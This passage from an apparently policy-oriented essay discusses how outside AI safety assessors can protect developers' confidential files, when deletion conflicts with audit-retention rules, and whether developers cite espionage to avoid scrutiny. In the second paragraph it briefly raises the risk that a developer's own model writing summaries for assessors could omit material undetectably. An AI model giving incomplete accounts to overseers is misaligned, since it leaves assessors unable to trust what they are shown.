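An assessor should protect a developer's file at a security level no lower than the one the developer claims. A 50-person firm couldn't run its whole business at SL4, but it could keep the file on a few computers in a locked room with no network connection. The client should have someone test these protections before handing over any documents, as the Pentagon does with CMMC assessment firms. California's power to suspend an IVO for weak cybersecurity at the IVO itself may come too late for a developer whose file has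 already been stolen. The EU's AI Act requires authorities to protect the information they collect, ask only for what they strictly need and delete it once they no longer need it. A board or insurer isn't such an authority, so it has to write these duties into a contract.

**Keeping papers on the premises** is already normal for METR's team at Anthropic, which works on the company's hardware. This leaves one fewer copy to steal but lets the developer see more easily what the assessors suspect. The team could instead bring its own encrypted computers, leave them in a safe in the building and keep the keys. Brundage and colleagues suggest that only part of the team see the most sensitive material, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest using AI to summarise what is too sensitive to share. Assessors should be wary of a summary written by the developer's own model,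 since an omission would be hard to detect.

Copies should go only to people who need them for a decision. A regulator deciding whether a claim is false may need the evidence on that claim, but not a map of the whole network. Other readers can rely on a published summary.

Deleting an assessor's records conflicts with the rules for financial auditors, who must keep their working papers for seven years in the US so that inspectors and courts can read them. As a compromise, the assessor could delete the network plans and staff names after a few months but keep a cryptographic fingerprint of each document, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the text. The developer would keep the originals for seven years. A court could then demand a document and check that it was unchanged. If the developer had destroyed it, the assessor's fingerprint would show that it was missing.

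The contract should also require deletion if the assessor gets a new owner. According to The AZB's *FBI Arrests Former OpenAI Engineer Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device*, OpenAI was in early talks in October to buy the security firm Trail of Bits. If such a firm had assessed one of the buyer's rivals, the buyer would acquire the rival's file. Finally, the contract should require the assessor to report a suspected breach to the developer and the client within a day or two and update them as it learns more, so that they aren't relying on an early estimate like the OCC's.

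### Whether secrecy is an excuse

Critics can reasonably object that developers use the fear of spies to avoid scrutiny. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that the information an assessor needs to judge a risk may be something the developer considers a trade secret, and that disputes over such information have led to redactions (CNA, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*). OpenAI said that the three researchers it dismissed this autumn had broken its rules on sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and fear that such dismissals will stop employees from discussing safety.

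Assessors' own caution can have a similar effect. METR's confidentiality policy tells staff not to use non-public information when commenting on developers, and to avoid blanket statements about them outside official communications. METR also showed its August account of its own breaches to several AI companies before publication, and made minor changes to the wording. These practices are sensible for an organisation that depends on trust, but the public hears less from the best-informed people as a result.

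The breaches show that the risk is real, so developers shouldn't have to give the full file to everyone who asks. But each refusal should be checked against how widely the developer shares the same material internally. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that anyone there with access to the code could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work, according to The Indian Express. OpenAI says it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls. A developer that lets hundreds of engineers read a document but calls it too sensitive to show one vetted assessor in a locked room is probably refusing for some reason other than espionage.

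In October METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access. Private interviews add little risk if the notes stay on the premises, and a published list of refusals needn't reveal what the developer withheld. A developer that cites espionage as a reason to withhold something should have to name it and offer a safer way to examine it, such as a visit by one specialist. If it offers none, the assessor should report that part of the defences as unexamined and leave it out of any passing grade.
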